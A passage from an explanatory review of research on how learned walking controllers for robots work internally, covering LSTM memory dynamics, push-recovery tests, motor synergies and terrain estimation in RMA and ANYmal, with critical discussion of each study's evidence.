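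A third dimension can untangle the figure eight. Adding the coordinate $\beta\cos t$ puts the two passes through the origin at heights $\beta$ and $-\beta$, and with $\beta = 1$ the ratio for that pair of moments falls from 40 to about 1. (Rush and colleagues print the curve with $\cos 2t$ in place of $\sin 2t$. At $\beta = 0$ that formula gives an arc traced back and forth, which is also badly tangled but isn't a figure eight.)

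A recurrent network with no external input obeys $\dot{x} = f(x)$, so its current state alone determines where it goes next. Its path can't cross itself, and where two branches of the path pass close together, a little noise can move the state onto the wrong one. Muscles and motors are driven from outside, so their paths can cross freely. A path is more tangled the closer it comes to crossing itself in this way. In monkeys turning a pedal, motor cortex activity was less tangled than muscle activity. Rush and colleagues found the same pattern in the robot, where the recurrent state was less tangled than the torques for every type of walking they tried. Tangling was greater in a controller that also received its own previous torques as input.

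A self-driven rhythm requires low tangling, but low tangling can have other causes. In the earlier example, the angle and speed of the trotting robot's hip trace a circle once both are scaled to the same size. A layer that copied those two sensor readings would have a tangling score below 1 without generating a rhythm.

### Walking backwards and walking faster

The robot's memory differs from monkey motor cortex when the direction of movement reverses. When monkeys switch from pedalling forwards to backwards, their muscle signals go round their orbits in the opposite direction, but the orbits in motor cortex go round the same way. Rush and colleagues commanded the robot to walk forwards, backwards, left and right, and to turn each way while walking forwards, with 100 simulated robots for each command. The orbits of both the torques and the memory reversed direction.

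Reversing direction should raise tangling. Two unit circles in the same plane, travelled in opposite directions, meet with opposed velocities, and $Q$ is again 40. The robot's memory avoids this by keeping the two orbits apart. If one circle lies 2 units above the other, $Q$ drops below 1. The network and the cortex both keep tangling low, but by different arrangements, so a low $Q$ does not show that the network works the way the brain does.

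The orbits also differ with speed. At seven commanded speeds from 0.8 to 2 metres a second, the memory's orbit stayed elliptical but stretched as the robot went faster. Rush and colleagues expected the orbits to occupy different places, because an added input cannot speed up the flow through a given region of the state space. A recurrent network has to move to another region to go round faster. The stride rate rose only from about 1.8 to 2.3 a second, so most of the extra speed came from longer strides. If the robot matched the commanded speeds, its strides lengthened from 0.44 to 0.87 metres.

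In the first three principal components, the orbits did not form the stack that researchers had found in monkeys. Rush and colleagues therefore averaged the memory over a stride at each of seven speeds and found the unit vector $d$ that maximises $\|Xd\|$, where each row of $X$ holds one speed's average in principal components 3 to 12. The elliptical orbits do form a stack along this speed axis.

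The procedure picks the direction in which the seven averages differ most and then plots those same averages along it. Since the commanded speed is also an input to the network, some separation was likely. The evidence would be stronger if an eighth speed fell in the right place on an axis fitted to the other seven. Pushing the network's state along the axis while keeping the command unchanged would test whether the robot's speed depends on the state's position along that axis.

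### What the memory does without input

To see what the memory contributes by itself, one can cut off its input. Write one update of the LSTM as $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, u_t)$, where $h$ holds the 256 memory values and $u$ is the signal from the earlier layers. A fixed point for zero input is a state with $h^* = F(h^*, 0)$. The usual way to find one is to start from a random $h$ and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

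$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h, 0) - h\|^2$$

Rush and colleagues ran such a search for fixed points from many random starts and merged the end points that coincided. They then computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at each fixed point. If an eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, a small deviation in the corresponding direction shrinks at each step; at 0.9, it halves in about seven steps. If the absolute value is above 1, the deviation grows. A fixed point is an attractor if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. If some are above and some below, it is a saddle, which draws the state in along some directions and pushes it away along others.

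Two controllers differed in how training adjusted the memory. Training traced errors back through 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) for the robust controller, but only 4 (80 milliseconds) for the fragile one. The robust controller had three fixed points, two attractors with a saddle between them, all inside the orbit that the memory follows during walking. The fragile controller had seven: two attractors, four saddles and one marginal point on the border between stable and unstable.

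When Rush and colleagues set the sensory input to zero and commanded the robots to stand, the fragile controller stepped in place while the robust one stood still. They connect the stepping to the more complicated set of fixed points. The link is loose, because the layers before the LSTM add constant terms, so the LSTM still receives a nonzero input when the sensory input is zero. They expect that both robots would have stood still without those constants.

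When the robust controller's memory started near its fixed points and received no input, it spiralled into one of the two attractors. A memory that generated its own rhythm would have kept cycling. This suggests that the walking rhythm depends on sensor input, but does not prove it, because a search for fixed points would miss a self-sustaining orbit further out. The walking robot also never has zero input. Its input changes every 20 milliseconds, and each value of the input has its own set of fixed points.

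### Pushing the robot and pushing its memory

The labels "robust" and "fragile" come from a push test with 20,400 trials. Rush and colleagues tested three networks, the two LSTMs and a feedforward one, each trained with and without random pushes. They applied sideways forces of 17 sizes, from minus 4 to plus 4 times body weight, for 100 or 200 milliseconds, and tested each combination of size and duration on 100 robots.

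Without pushes in training, the feedforward network recovered more often than either LSTM. Training with pushes greatly improved the 16-step LSTM, which then reliably withstood pushes from −3.5 to +3 times body weight, while the 4-step LSTM managed −2.5 to +1.5. Rush and colleagues find this impressive because the training pushes never exceeded 0.23 times body weight in any direction. However, the training pushes lasted much longer than the test pushes, averaging a second because each had a 2% chance of ending at every step. The test was much closer to the training when measured by force multiplied by time, which is 0.23 body-weight seconds for the strongest training push of average length and 0.3 for a test push of 3 body weights over 100 milliseconds.

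They also added a displacement directly to the memory during walking, along one of its main principal components. The effect depended on timing. The same displacement left the gait permanently early or late if it pointed along the memory's direction of travel at that moment, but barely affected the cycle if it pointed across the orbit. A displacement along the fourth component had little effect.

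Any stable limit cycle behaves in roughly this way. In the simplest example, a state has radius $r$ and angle $\theta$ with

$$\dot{r} = \lambda(1 - r), \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega$$

A change in $r$ caused by a push decays at rate $\lambda$, but a push that moves $\theta$ forward leaves it permanently ahead, because the equations have no term that corrects it. Rush and colleagues read their result as evidence of the low-dimensional structure that experimenters found by perturbing monkeys' motor cortex. The result is consistent with that structure, but many other oscillating systems would be too.

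The experimenters shifted only the network's memory and left the legs where they were. If the memory merely followed the sensors, the legs would have pulled it back to the old timing. The shift lasted, so the memory must help set the timing of the steps. The evidence is a handful of single trials, and the group got the same result when it repeated them in a later paper.

### Walking with the memory held still

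According to the abstract of the fixed-point study, fragile robots keep walking when the experimenters set the recurrent state to zero, a sign that the robots rely more on their sensors and less on memory. The results section gives no data for this.

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, did a similar experiment on a more robust controller, trained on stairs, slopes and rough ground with random pushes. They held every recurrent unit at its average value over a stride, which turns the LSTM into a feedforward network, $a_t = \pi(o_t, \bar{h})$. The robot still walked, at 1.6 metres a second instead of the commanded 2. So a robot's ability to walk without a working memory doesn't show that its controller is fragile, although zeroing a state and holding it at its average are different interventions. For this robot, the feedback loop through the body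 was enough to sustain a gait, and the memory made it faster.

The memory mattered far more when the robot lost its balance. Rush, Heckman and colleagues pushed the robots sideways with 3.5 times body weight for 80 milliseconds as the left front and right hind feet landed. With the controller intact, the robot recovered by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side. In batches of 400 trials, the researchers held random sets of recurrent units at their average values and looked for units that were often among those held when the robot fell. Holding seven of the 128 cell units cut the recovery rate from 100% to 3%. Randomly chosen units had a comparable effect only when nearly all 128 were held.

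They also ranked units by gradient times activity, an estimate of how much each unit contributes to the hip's torque. Recovery fell to 42% when they held the four output units that stood out most. Only two of the seven critical cell units had appeared in the gradient analysis, so a search restricted to the hip's movement would have missed the other five.

The sensors also mattered. Setting the sideways velocity reading to zero during the push reduced recovery to zero, and removing the roll rate reduced it to 12%. During ordinary walking, setting the forward velocity reading to zero made the robot run faster and faster until it fell. Rush, Heckman and colleagues attribute this to runaway feedback, because the network's input indicated that the robot was stationary no matter how fast it moved.

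These recovery figures are for pushes at one moment in the stride. With the same controller, recovery fell from 98% for pushes at the start of the gait cycle to 5% for pushes 200 milliseconds later. Averaged over the whole cycle, it was 54.1% for pushes at 3.5 times body weight. The seven units are critical for recovering from one kind of push at one point in the stride, and recovery from other pushes may depend on other units.

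### Can one controller of each kind support a general claim?

The claim that fragile controllers have more saddles rests on one trained network of each kind. If the number of fixed points varied at random between training runs, a single pair would show the claimed order about half the time. With five networks of each kind, all five fragile ones would rank above the other five by chance once in 252 cases.

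The number of fixed points might instead reflect how far training has progressed. According to Rush's thesis, *Neural Basis of Locomotion in Legged Robots* (2024), the fixed points of these networks become more complex as training goes on, so a network with seven might have trained for longer or learned faster. Testing this would require counting fixed points at several stages of training in many networks and checking whether the count predicts falls among networks at the same stage. Even a reliable correlation would not establish the cause, because none of these studies removed a saddle to see whether balance improved.

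The evidence for the orbits is stronger. Rush and colleagues report that controllers trained from different random starting weights had different unit activities but nearly identical orbits. However, these orbits do not distinguish good controllers from bad ones. The study that found them used a 4-step training window, the same setting that produced the fragile controller in the push test.

### A rhythm without any memory

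The robot that walked with its memory held still shows that a feedforward network can keep a rhythm. A small example shows how. Let $x$ be the angle of a leg that swings freely, and let the policy set its acceleration from the sensed angle and speed:

$$\ddot{x} = -\omega^2 x + \mu\left(1 - x^2 - \frac{\dot{x}^2}{\omega^2}\right)\dot{x}$$

This function has no memory and no clock. When the swing is small, the bracket is positive and the second term pushes the leg in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy. When the swing is too large, the bracket is negative and the term slows the leg. The leg settles into $x = \cos\omega t$, a stable limit cycle. The leg's angle and speed carry the state that a recurrent network could store in its memory. If an experimenter froze the sensor readings, the command would immediately become constant and the rhythm would stop. While the leg swings,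 the hidden activations of such a network would still trace closed orbits, even though it has no memory.

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, examined a feedforward policy of this kind. It controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane, through two hidden layers of 256 units. They recorded 5,000 body states from five runs, placed them on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar states together, and grouped them into clusters. They chose the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one, as measured by the entropy

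$$H_c = -\sum_i p(i) \sum_j p(j \mid i)\,\log p(j \mid i)$$

The method gave ten clusters, which Yasui and colleagues call phases. The runner passes through phases 0 to 5 in order, from flight through landing on the front leg to take-off. From phase 5 it returns to phase 0 in 51% of cases and continues to phase 6 in 45%. The second route is a longer cycle through phases 6 to 9, in which the runner leans further back and lands on its hind leg or on both legs.

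To find what decides between the routes, Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple model to the policy's actions in each phase that adds up a separate curve for each sensor reading. The fits explained between 61% and 90% of the variance. In phase 5, the body's pitching speed contributed more to the joint torques when phase 6 came next. They infer that the policy switches route according to this speed. They did not test this by altering the reading at that moment, and the difference could also arise because the body pitches faster before the longer route, whatever the policy does.

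The phases that Yasui and colleagues found are much shorter than stance or swing. In their transition table, only 244 of the 5,000 states lead to another state in the same cluster, so a phase usually lasts a single control step. The selection rule favours such short phases. A phase that always lasted three steps would have an entropy of 0.64 even if the order of the phases never varied, because the next state is sometimes in the same phase and sometimes not. Yasui and colleagues also write that the policy "internally" acquires the phases, but they clustered the positions and speeds of the body and did not examine the hidden layers, so the phases describe the rhythm of the closed loop.

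### Does the network respond differently in stance and swing?

One can ask about the network itself by measuring how its output would change if its input changed slightly. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, did this for feedforward policies that control Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In their flat-ground task a policy has 48 inputs and 12 outputs, so its sensitivity at any moment is a 12 by 48 matrix $J = \partial a/\partial o$, the Jacobian. They summarise the matrix by its effective rank, computed from its singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the strength of the response along each independent direction:

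$$\mathrm{erank}(J) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3. Values of 4, 1 and 1 give about 2.4, because one direction dominates.

Tommaselli and colleagues trained 15 plain networks and 15 of a design called SimBa, which normalises its inputs and layers and adds shortcuts around blocks of layers. Over all states, the two families had almost the same effective rank, 9.85 and 9.77. SimBa policies had an effective rank 1.36 higher with at most one foot on the ground than with three or four, while the difference for plain networks was only 0.11. Every SimBa policy showed a larger difference than every plain one. The comparison includes five random seeds for each network size, replication that the fixed-point study lacks.

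The meaning of the difference is less certain. The analysis leaves out moments with two feet down, which make up much of a trot, and the three-or-four-feet group includes robots standing still. The analysis therefore describes how the body is supported rather than the progress of a stride. The size of the effect also depends on the sensors' units. Tommaselli and colleagues scaled each reading by its typical spread; in raw units the difference shrank to 0.30 against −0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Each rank also comes from an average over 64 states, so a higher value may reflect responses that vary from state to state rather than a broader response at any one of them.

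A larger difference does not guarantee a better controller either. Doubling the number of optimisation passes per batch of data gave the largest plain network a difference of 1.24, close to SimBa's, but that network's reward for a regular trot fell from 8.45 to 7.35.

SimBa policies also moved more smoothly, with about half as much high-frequency joint motion (jitter) in simulation. Across ten policies, higher rank correlated with less jitter (−0.65), but within the SimBa family alone, higher rank correlated with more. According to the appendix, the association does not establish that raising the rank reduces jitter.

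The same study included H1, a humanoid robot with 19 controlled joints, but did not compare foot contacts on it. On H1, the SimBa networks used about 24 more dimensions in their last hidden layer than the plain networks. They also had lower jitter, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tommaselli and colleagues note that smoother movement on H1 can come with less accurate tracking of the commanded speed.

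## Do learned controllers move many joints through a few shared patterns?

A walking controller has to set a dozen or more motors at every step, even when the gait is simple. Animals face a harder version of this problem. A human body has about 600 muscles, far more than it has joints, so infinitely many combinations of muscle activity can produce the same movement. Researchers call this the degrees-of-freedom problem, after the work of the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. He proposed that the nervous system drives muscles in groups, called synergies, each through one shared signal.

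Researchers find only a few such groups, or synergies, in animals. According to *Control Synergies for Rapid Stabilization and Enlarged Region of Attraction*, four synergies can explain how cats hold their posture. Humans use the same five for walking and running, and a shift in the timing of one of them distinguishes the two gaits. If trained networks also work this way, a researcher could describe a policy with twelve outputs using three or four signals, which would make it much easier to interpret.

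### Counting the patterns

To look for synergies, researchers record the commands to $m$ joints over $T$ time steps in a matrix $A$ and approximate it by a product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx WC$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $W$ is a pattern that fixes how much each joint takes part, and the matching row of $C$ gives the strength of that pattern over time. PCA finds the $W$ and $C$ with the smallest squared error, after subtracting each joint's average. Non-negative matrix factorisation also requires every entry to be zero or more, which suits muscles because they can only pull. The usual score is the variance accounted for,

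$$\mathrm{VAF} = 1 - \frac{\|A - WC\|_F^2}{\|A\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The number of synergies is then the smallest $k$ that reaches some threshold, often 90%.

Here are commands to a hip, a knee and an ankle at four moments of a stride:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 & -6 & -1\\ 6 & -2 & -6 & 2\\ 3 & 2 & -3 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 2 & -2\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

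The squared entries on the left add up to 180. If we keep only the first pattern, the squared error is 18, so the VAF is exactly 90%. With a 90% threshold, the leg has one synergy, in which hip, knee and ankle always move in the ratio 2:2:1, and with a 95% threshold it has two. With only the first pattern, the predicted ankle command at the second moment is 0, but the actual command is 2.

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to average the VAF over every possible number of patterns. Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, take this measure, the synergy level, from earlier work by Chai and Hayashibe:

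$$\zeta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{VAF}_n$$

For the leg above, $\zeta = (0.9 + 1 + 1)/3 \approx 0.97$. The lowest possible value, reached when the variance is spread evenly, is 0.67 with three joints and 0.58 with six, so the same score means different things for bodies with different numbers of joints.

### Synergy rises during training

Chai and Hayashibe (2020), in *Motor Synergy Development in High-Performing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether synergies develop when the reward includes performance and energy use but no term for synergy. They trained three simulated runners for 3 million steps each: HalfCheetah, a heavier HalfCheetah, and FullCheetah, which moves in three dimensions. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, and applied PCA to the joint torques at successive stages of training.

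Synergy rose as the runners improved, and it rose further with SAC, the algorithm that also earned more reward. According to the press release on the study, Tohoku University's *深層強化学習による運動学習過程におけるシナジー発現プロセスの存在を実証* (2020), the joints within one leg came to move in phase, although the algorithms had no information about which joint belonged to which leg. Synergy tracked speed per unit of energy better than it tracked speed or energy alone. Tohoku University (2021) announced that the same laboratory later found a similar link in a simulated arm with seven joints.

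A correlation can't establish Chai and Hayashibe's conclusion that robots with many joints need synergy to move efficiently. To test it, one would have to prevent the synergy from forming and see whether efficiency drops.

Less random movement could also produce part of the rise. Tanaka and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning starts from nearly random actions and becomes more regular. Suppose six joints follow a single shared pattern with a total variance of 6, and each joint also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The first component then accounts for 7/12 of the variance, or 58%, and the synergy level is 0.79. If the noise variance falls to 0.1 while the shared pattern stays the same, the first component accounts for 92% and the synergy level is 0.96. Measuring each stage of training with exploration noise switched off would remove this effect.

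### Patterns inside the network

Torques are a network's output, and joints can move together without any shared signal inside the network. Gupta, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *MetaMorph*, looked for synergies in a transformer's attention instead. They trained one network to control 100 simulated robots with different bodies, each with 15 to 20 motorised joints. Every limb is a token, and the attention matrix $A$ holds the weights with which each limb (row) draws information from every other (column). They summarised it by its stable rank, computed from the singular values $\sigma_i$:

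$$\mathrm{sr}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

The stable rank of the attention matrix is 10 if each of ten limbs attends only to itself, and 1 if all ten attend only to the same limb. For two robots walking on flat ground, the stable rank was small and alternated between two values. Gupta and colleagues matched these values to attention maps in which groups of limbs were active together, and concluded that the network switches between synergies.

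The low stable rank is weak evidence of grouping, because attention spread evenly over all limbs also has a stable rank of 1. A network that had learned no grouping could score just as low, so the right baseline is an untrained copy. The alternation is more interesting, but it could follow from joint readings that repeat with every stride, as could the closed orbits in a walking robot's memory. Attention weights also show only where a limb's token gets information. Because each token keeps its own vector too, two limbs that read from the same source can still receive different commands.

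The controller for the four-legged robot HOUND uses shared patterns by design. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of the robot to compute 180,000 short movements, totalling 15.5 hours. They trained a network to compress these movements into a common latent space and decode points in that space into joint torques, with a separate decoder for each gait. The walking policy then chooses a latent action at each step, selects trot or bound, and adds its own correction to the decoded torque. On stairs, the robot trotted down at a commanded 1 metre a second and bounded at 4.3.

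Latent actions from a policy like this should cluster by gait, but that would not show that reinforcement learning produces such clusters. The latent space was learned before the policy, from data already divided into gaits. Each gait also has its own decoder, so the same latent action can produce different torques in a trot and in a bound. Decoding latent actions recorded in a trot with the bounding decoder would show how much of the gait comes from the latent action and how much from the decoder.

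### Building synergies in

Other researchers impose synergies on a controller and test whether it learns better. They usually do this with a simulated human body, which has so many muscles that ordinary reinforcement learning is slow.

Berg, Caggiano and Kumar (2023), in *SAR*, worked with a hand of 39 muscles and a pair of legs with 80. They first trained a policy on an easy task, recorded its muscle activity, and extracted 20 patterns by PCA followed by independent component analysis, a related method that looks for statistically independent signals. A new policy then learned a harder task with an action that blends the two routes:

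$$a^* = \varphi\, a^{\mathrm{SAR}} + (1-\varphi)\, a^{O}$$

Here $a^{\mathrm{SAR}}$ is the muscle activity that the 20 patterns produce, $a^{O}$ sets each muscle separately, and $\varphi$ is the weight on the patterns. The hand policy has to output 59 numbers instead of 39, so it searches a larger space, but that space includes useful directions. This policy succeeded in over 70% of attempts to turn 100 different objects in the hand, compared with under 20% for policies without the patterns. The leg policy learned to walk over stairs and hills within 4 million steps, while the baselines learned nothing useful in the same number of steps. For the legs, $\varphi = 1$ was enough, so 20 signals controlled all 80 muscles.

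Twenty patterns captured just over 80% of the variance, but twenty is not a small number for a hand with 39 muscles. Twenty patterns would capture 51% even if the muscles varied independently and by equal amounts.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DynSyn*, object that patterns taken from a first policy depend heavily on how that policy's training went. Without using a policy, their method moves the joints of the simulated body at random speeds, records how each muscle's length changes, and groups muscles whose lengths change together. The controller then learns one action per group, plus a correction for each muscle, with the limit on corrections rising gradually during training. They tested this on bodies ranging from a 39-muscle hand to a full human body with 700 muscles, and report that other algorithms failed to control the full body.

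Synergies do not always improve learning. In *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026), a simulated walker that controlled each muscle independently learned faster and reached a higher final reward than one that used synergies, across five random seeds on uneven ground. The synergy controller was more realistic, with muscle activity that stayed within the range of human variation for all eight muscles examined. Both this study and SAR used human walking, so the different results must come from something else, such as the muscle model, the algorithm or the order in which training introduced harder tasks.

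Tanaka and colleagues use synergy to judge recorded demonstrations. SynIL cuts each recording into short windows, computes the synergy level of each, and adds a term for how much the robot moves:

$$\xi = \log \zeta + \eta \log \bar\sigma$$

Without the second term, a robot that stood still would score well. A learned reward model spreads the score over individual steps, and an algorithm that learns only from recordings then trains a policy on that reward. On nine datasets of simulated running, the correlation between the learned and true rewards ranged from 0.53 to 0.996. SynIL beat behaviour cloning on eight of the nine and lost on the other, though one of the wins was only 72.0 to 71.7. The largest gains came on recordings of mixed quality. On one dataset that ranged from low to moderate skill, behaviour cloning scored 14.4 and SynIL 99.9. SynIL also did better on demonstrations from six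 people of varying skill operating a simulated arm. Success rose from 56.7% to 94.0% on the Can task and from 24.0% to 49.3% on the Square task.

Tanaka and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.05 because that value gave the highest correlation with the true reward, so they acknowledge that the method used some reward information. They don't report how each term performs alone. With this $\eta$, doubling the spread of the movement raises the score as much as a 3.5% rise in synergy level does. Faster runners tend to move their legs more, so in running the movement term could account for some of the correlation. They accept that a repeated failure can be highly coordinated and that a successful recovery can use many dimensions.

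These methods show that good movements exist within or near a small set of patterns. They don't show whether an unconstrained network finds those patterns by itself.

### Other reasons for movement to look simple

Rhythm alone produces a low count. Let each of twelve joints follow a sine wave at the stride rate, with its own size $b_i$ and timing $\phi_i$. Then

$$b_i \sin(\omega t + \phi_i) = (b_i\cos\phi_i)\,\sin\omega t + (b_i\sin\phi_i)\,\cos\omega t$$

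If every joint follows a sine wave at the stride rate, each is a mixture of the same two waves, so two components account for 100% of the variance whatever the joints' timings. Twelve unconnected controllers that shared only a stride rate would therefore appear to have two synergies. Real joint movements are less smooth, but adding a second wave at twice the stride rate raises the count only to four. One simple check is to shift each joint's recording by a random part of a stride, which destroys the coordination between joints but keeps their rhythm. If the count barely changes, it reflects the shared rhythm rather than coordination.

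The body itself also links movements. DynSyn derives its groups entirely from how muscles attach to bones, without a controller. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Common kinematic synergies of various human locomotor behaviours*, found that three patterns account for over 90% of the variance in six leg-joint motions across 36 tasks, including walking, hopping and standing up. They interpreted this as the reuse of a few motor modules, but also found a possible link to biomechanical constraints.

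Then there is the reward. Suppose three motors contribute to one push, $F = 2\tau_1 + 2\tau_2 + \tau_3$, and the reward penalises $\tau_1^2 + \tau_2^2 + \tau_3^2$. The cheapest solution is

$$(\tau_1, \tau_2, \tau_3) = \frac{F}{9}\,(2, 2, 1)$$

The torques keep the same ratio however hard the push, so anything that minimises this cost will show one synergy, whether it is a network, an equation or a brain. Li and Hayashibe (2025), in *Motor synergy and energy efficiency emerge in whole-body locomotion learning*, note that optimal control, which computes the best movement for a stated cost, had already generated synergistic arm movements. Chai and Hayashibe's reward included energy use, so the correlation they found between synergy and efficiency may reflect this mathematical relationship.

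### Small components and the tests that remain

As with OpenVLA's activations, a component of the commands can have almost no variance and still matter. The tilting robot in the earlier example corrects a tilt of 0.01 with a command of −0.02. If the same motor also receives a stride signal of amplitude 1, the stride has a variance of 0.5, and corrections of that size have a variance of about 0.0004, less than 0.1% of the total. A description that keeps 99.9% of the variance could omit these corrections, and the robot falls without them.

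The sensitivity measurements on Spot, described earlier, give some reason to expect such components. An effective rank of almost ten, out of a possible twelve, is hard to reconcile with a controller that sends only three or four signals, even if averaging over states inflates the figure.

The direct test is to restrict a trained policy to its main patterns while the robot moves. With the patterns as columns of $W$, scaled to unit length and at right angles, each action becomes

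$$a \leftarrow \bar a + WW^\top(a - \bar a)$$

where $\bar a$ is the average action. The experimenter raises the number of patterns from one upwards and records when the robot can walk, and separately when it can survive a push. If walking needs three patterns and recovery needs ten, the three describe the gait and not the controller. Berg and colleagues came close with their legs, which walked on 20 patterns for 80 muscles, but they trained that policy within the patterns from the start.

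One could separate the effects of the reward and the body on these patterns by training the same robot with and without the energy penalty, over several random seeds, and comparing the results with patterns from random movement of the same body. Finding a shared signal inside the network also requires pushing the hidden state along one direction and checking whether the joints respond in the fixed ratio that the pattern predicts. Nobody appears to have run all these tests on one walking policy.

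## Does a walking policy know what ground it is on and what body it has?

A blind walking robot can infer the friction of the floor, the height of the next step or the weight on its back only from how its legs have moved. Researchers have found signs of such inferences inside several networks. The strength of this evidence depends on whether training forced the network to hold the information, and on whether anyone tested that the robot's movement relies on it.

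### How a student learns what its teacher was told

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller in two phases for the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot.

In the first phase, the policy learns by reinforcement with help from the simulator. At every step the simulator supplies 17 numbers $e_t$ that the real robot could not measure: the mass and position of a payload (three numbers), the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction and the local terrain height. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into a code of eight numbers, $z_t$, and the policy uses this code alongside its 30 ordinary readings $x_t$ and its previous action:

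$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Training adjusts $\mu$ and $\pi$ together to raise the reward. The eight numbers only have to carry information that helps the policy choose its action, so none of them has to represent friction.

In the second phase, a separate network $\phi$, the adaptation module, learns to produce the same code without the simulator's help. Its input is the last 50 steps, or half a second, of readings and actions:

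$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{minimise } \|\hat z_t - z_t\|^2$$

During this phase, the policy controls the simulated robots using the module's own estimates, which are useless at first, while the simulator supplies the correct code as the training label. If the policy used the correct code instead, the module's training data would include only robots that walk well, and none of the stumbles that the module's errors cause. On the real robot, the module updates the code ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

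The history reveals a payload because the load changes how far the knee settles from its target. By the motor formula, when a leg stands still and its knee motor has to supply a torque $T$, the knee settles at an angle $T/k_p$ short of the target. The A1's gain is 55, so a load that adds 2.2 newton-metres to $T$ widens the gap by 0.04 radians (a little over two degrees). The module receives both the target and the measured angle, so it can compute the gap. But a motor at 90% of its strength also widens the gap by 11%, the same as an 11% heavier load on a healthy motor.

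Kumar and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and argue that the code doesn't have to be correct about the physics, as long as it leads to the right action. In simulation, the version that estimated the code succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 56.5% for a version that estimated the 17 physical values directly. A number in the code that rises with payload might therefore also rise when motors weaken, and the network may never separate the two.

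The simulated trials also give evidence that the policy uses the code. The robot's physical properties changed about once a second on average, and each success rate is an average over three trained policies with 1,000 episodes each. The policy succeeded in 76.2% of episodes with the true code from the simulator and 73.5% with the module's estimates. With the module switched off, success fell to 52.1%, below the 62.4% of a policy trained without any code. So the policy had come to rely on the code, although the size of the drop also depends on what fills the eight inputs when the module is off. On the real A1, the policy without the module mostly stayed upright under payloads above 8 kg but didn't move forward, while the full system carried up to 12 kg.

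These tests treat the code as a whole. To look at individual numbers within it, Kumar and colleagues plotted single trials. When the robot walked onto an oiled plastic sheet with plastic-covered feet, the first and fifth numbers shifted as it slipped, and they stayed shifted after the stride had returned to roughly its old period. When someone threw a 5 kg bag onto its back, the second and seventh jumped. Each plot shows only two of the eight numbers, so it's unclear how specific the responses are. Knee torque also stayed higher in both trials, so these numbers may reflect how hard the legs are working rather than oil or weight.

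### Reading the ground from a student's hidden state

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, had used a similar scheme for ANYmal a year earlier. Their teacher receives 71 privileged numbers. About half are terrain heights around the feet, and the rest include the slope and friction under each foot, contacts of the feet, shins and thighs, and any external force on the body. An encoder turns them into a code $\bar l_t$ of 64 numbers. The student sees only proprioception, in a window $H$ of 100 readings taken every 20 milliseconds, and learns to match both the teacher's action and its code:

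$$\mathcal{L} = \|\bar a_t - a_t\|^2 + \|\bar l_t - l_t(H)\|^2$$

The second term had a limited effect. A student trained without it did about as well on slopes and against pushes, but climbed steps less reliably. The teacher mattered far more. A student with a 20-step window, trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher, did not learn to walk.

Lee and colleagues then froze the student and trained a decoder to estimate the privileged quantities from its hidden state, with an uncertainty for each one except the contacts. When the real robot crossed a wet whiteboard, the decoded friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped. It stayed low during the crossing and rose again about 2 seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The student's window is also 2 seconds long, so the estimate may recover only once the last slip has left the window. If this is right, the estimate decoded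 from a student with a 20-step window should recover in about 0.4 seconds.

The robot also carried a 10 kg payload, nearly a quarter of its total weight, and the decoder output a downward force on the body. In dense vegetation, it output a force against the direction of travel. The simulator had no payloads or plants, but it did apply external forces to the robot during training. The decoder can output only the 71 quantities on its list, so anything new has to appear as one of those. A force is a reasonable way to represent both the payload and the vegetation, but this doesn't show that the student distinguishes a load from a push.

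Lee and colleagues take the decoding as a strong sign that the student builds an internal representation of its environment and uses it to make decisions. However, the decoder receives the current observation as well as the student's code. The observation includes body velocity and recent joint errors, which also change when the robot slips, so some of the decoded information may not come from the code. Training a second decoder on the observation alone would show how much the code adds.

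The decoder results don't show whether the student uses the representation, but another analysis tests whether its actions depend on past contact with the terrain. When the left front foot hit the edge of a step, the robot lifted it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 cm compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground. Lee and colleagues computed how sensitive the foot's height command was to each past reading and found that it still responded strongly to readings from the collision more than a second later. Students with longer windows of past readings also climbed higher steps. The student's action therefore depends on its memory of the collision, but these results don't show whether that memory takes the form of an estimated terrain height.

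### How far a terrain estimate travels towards the action

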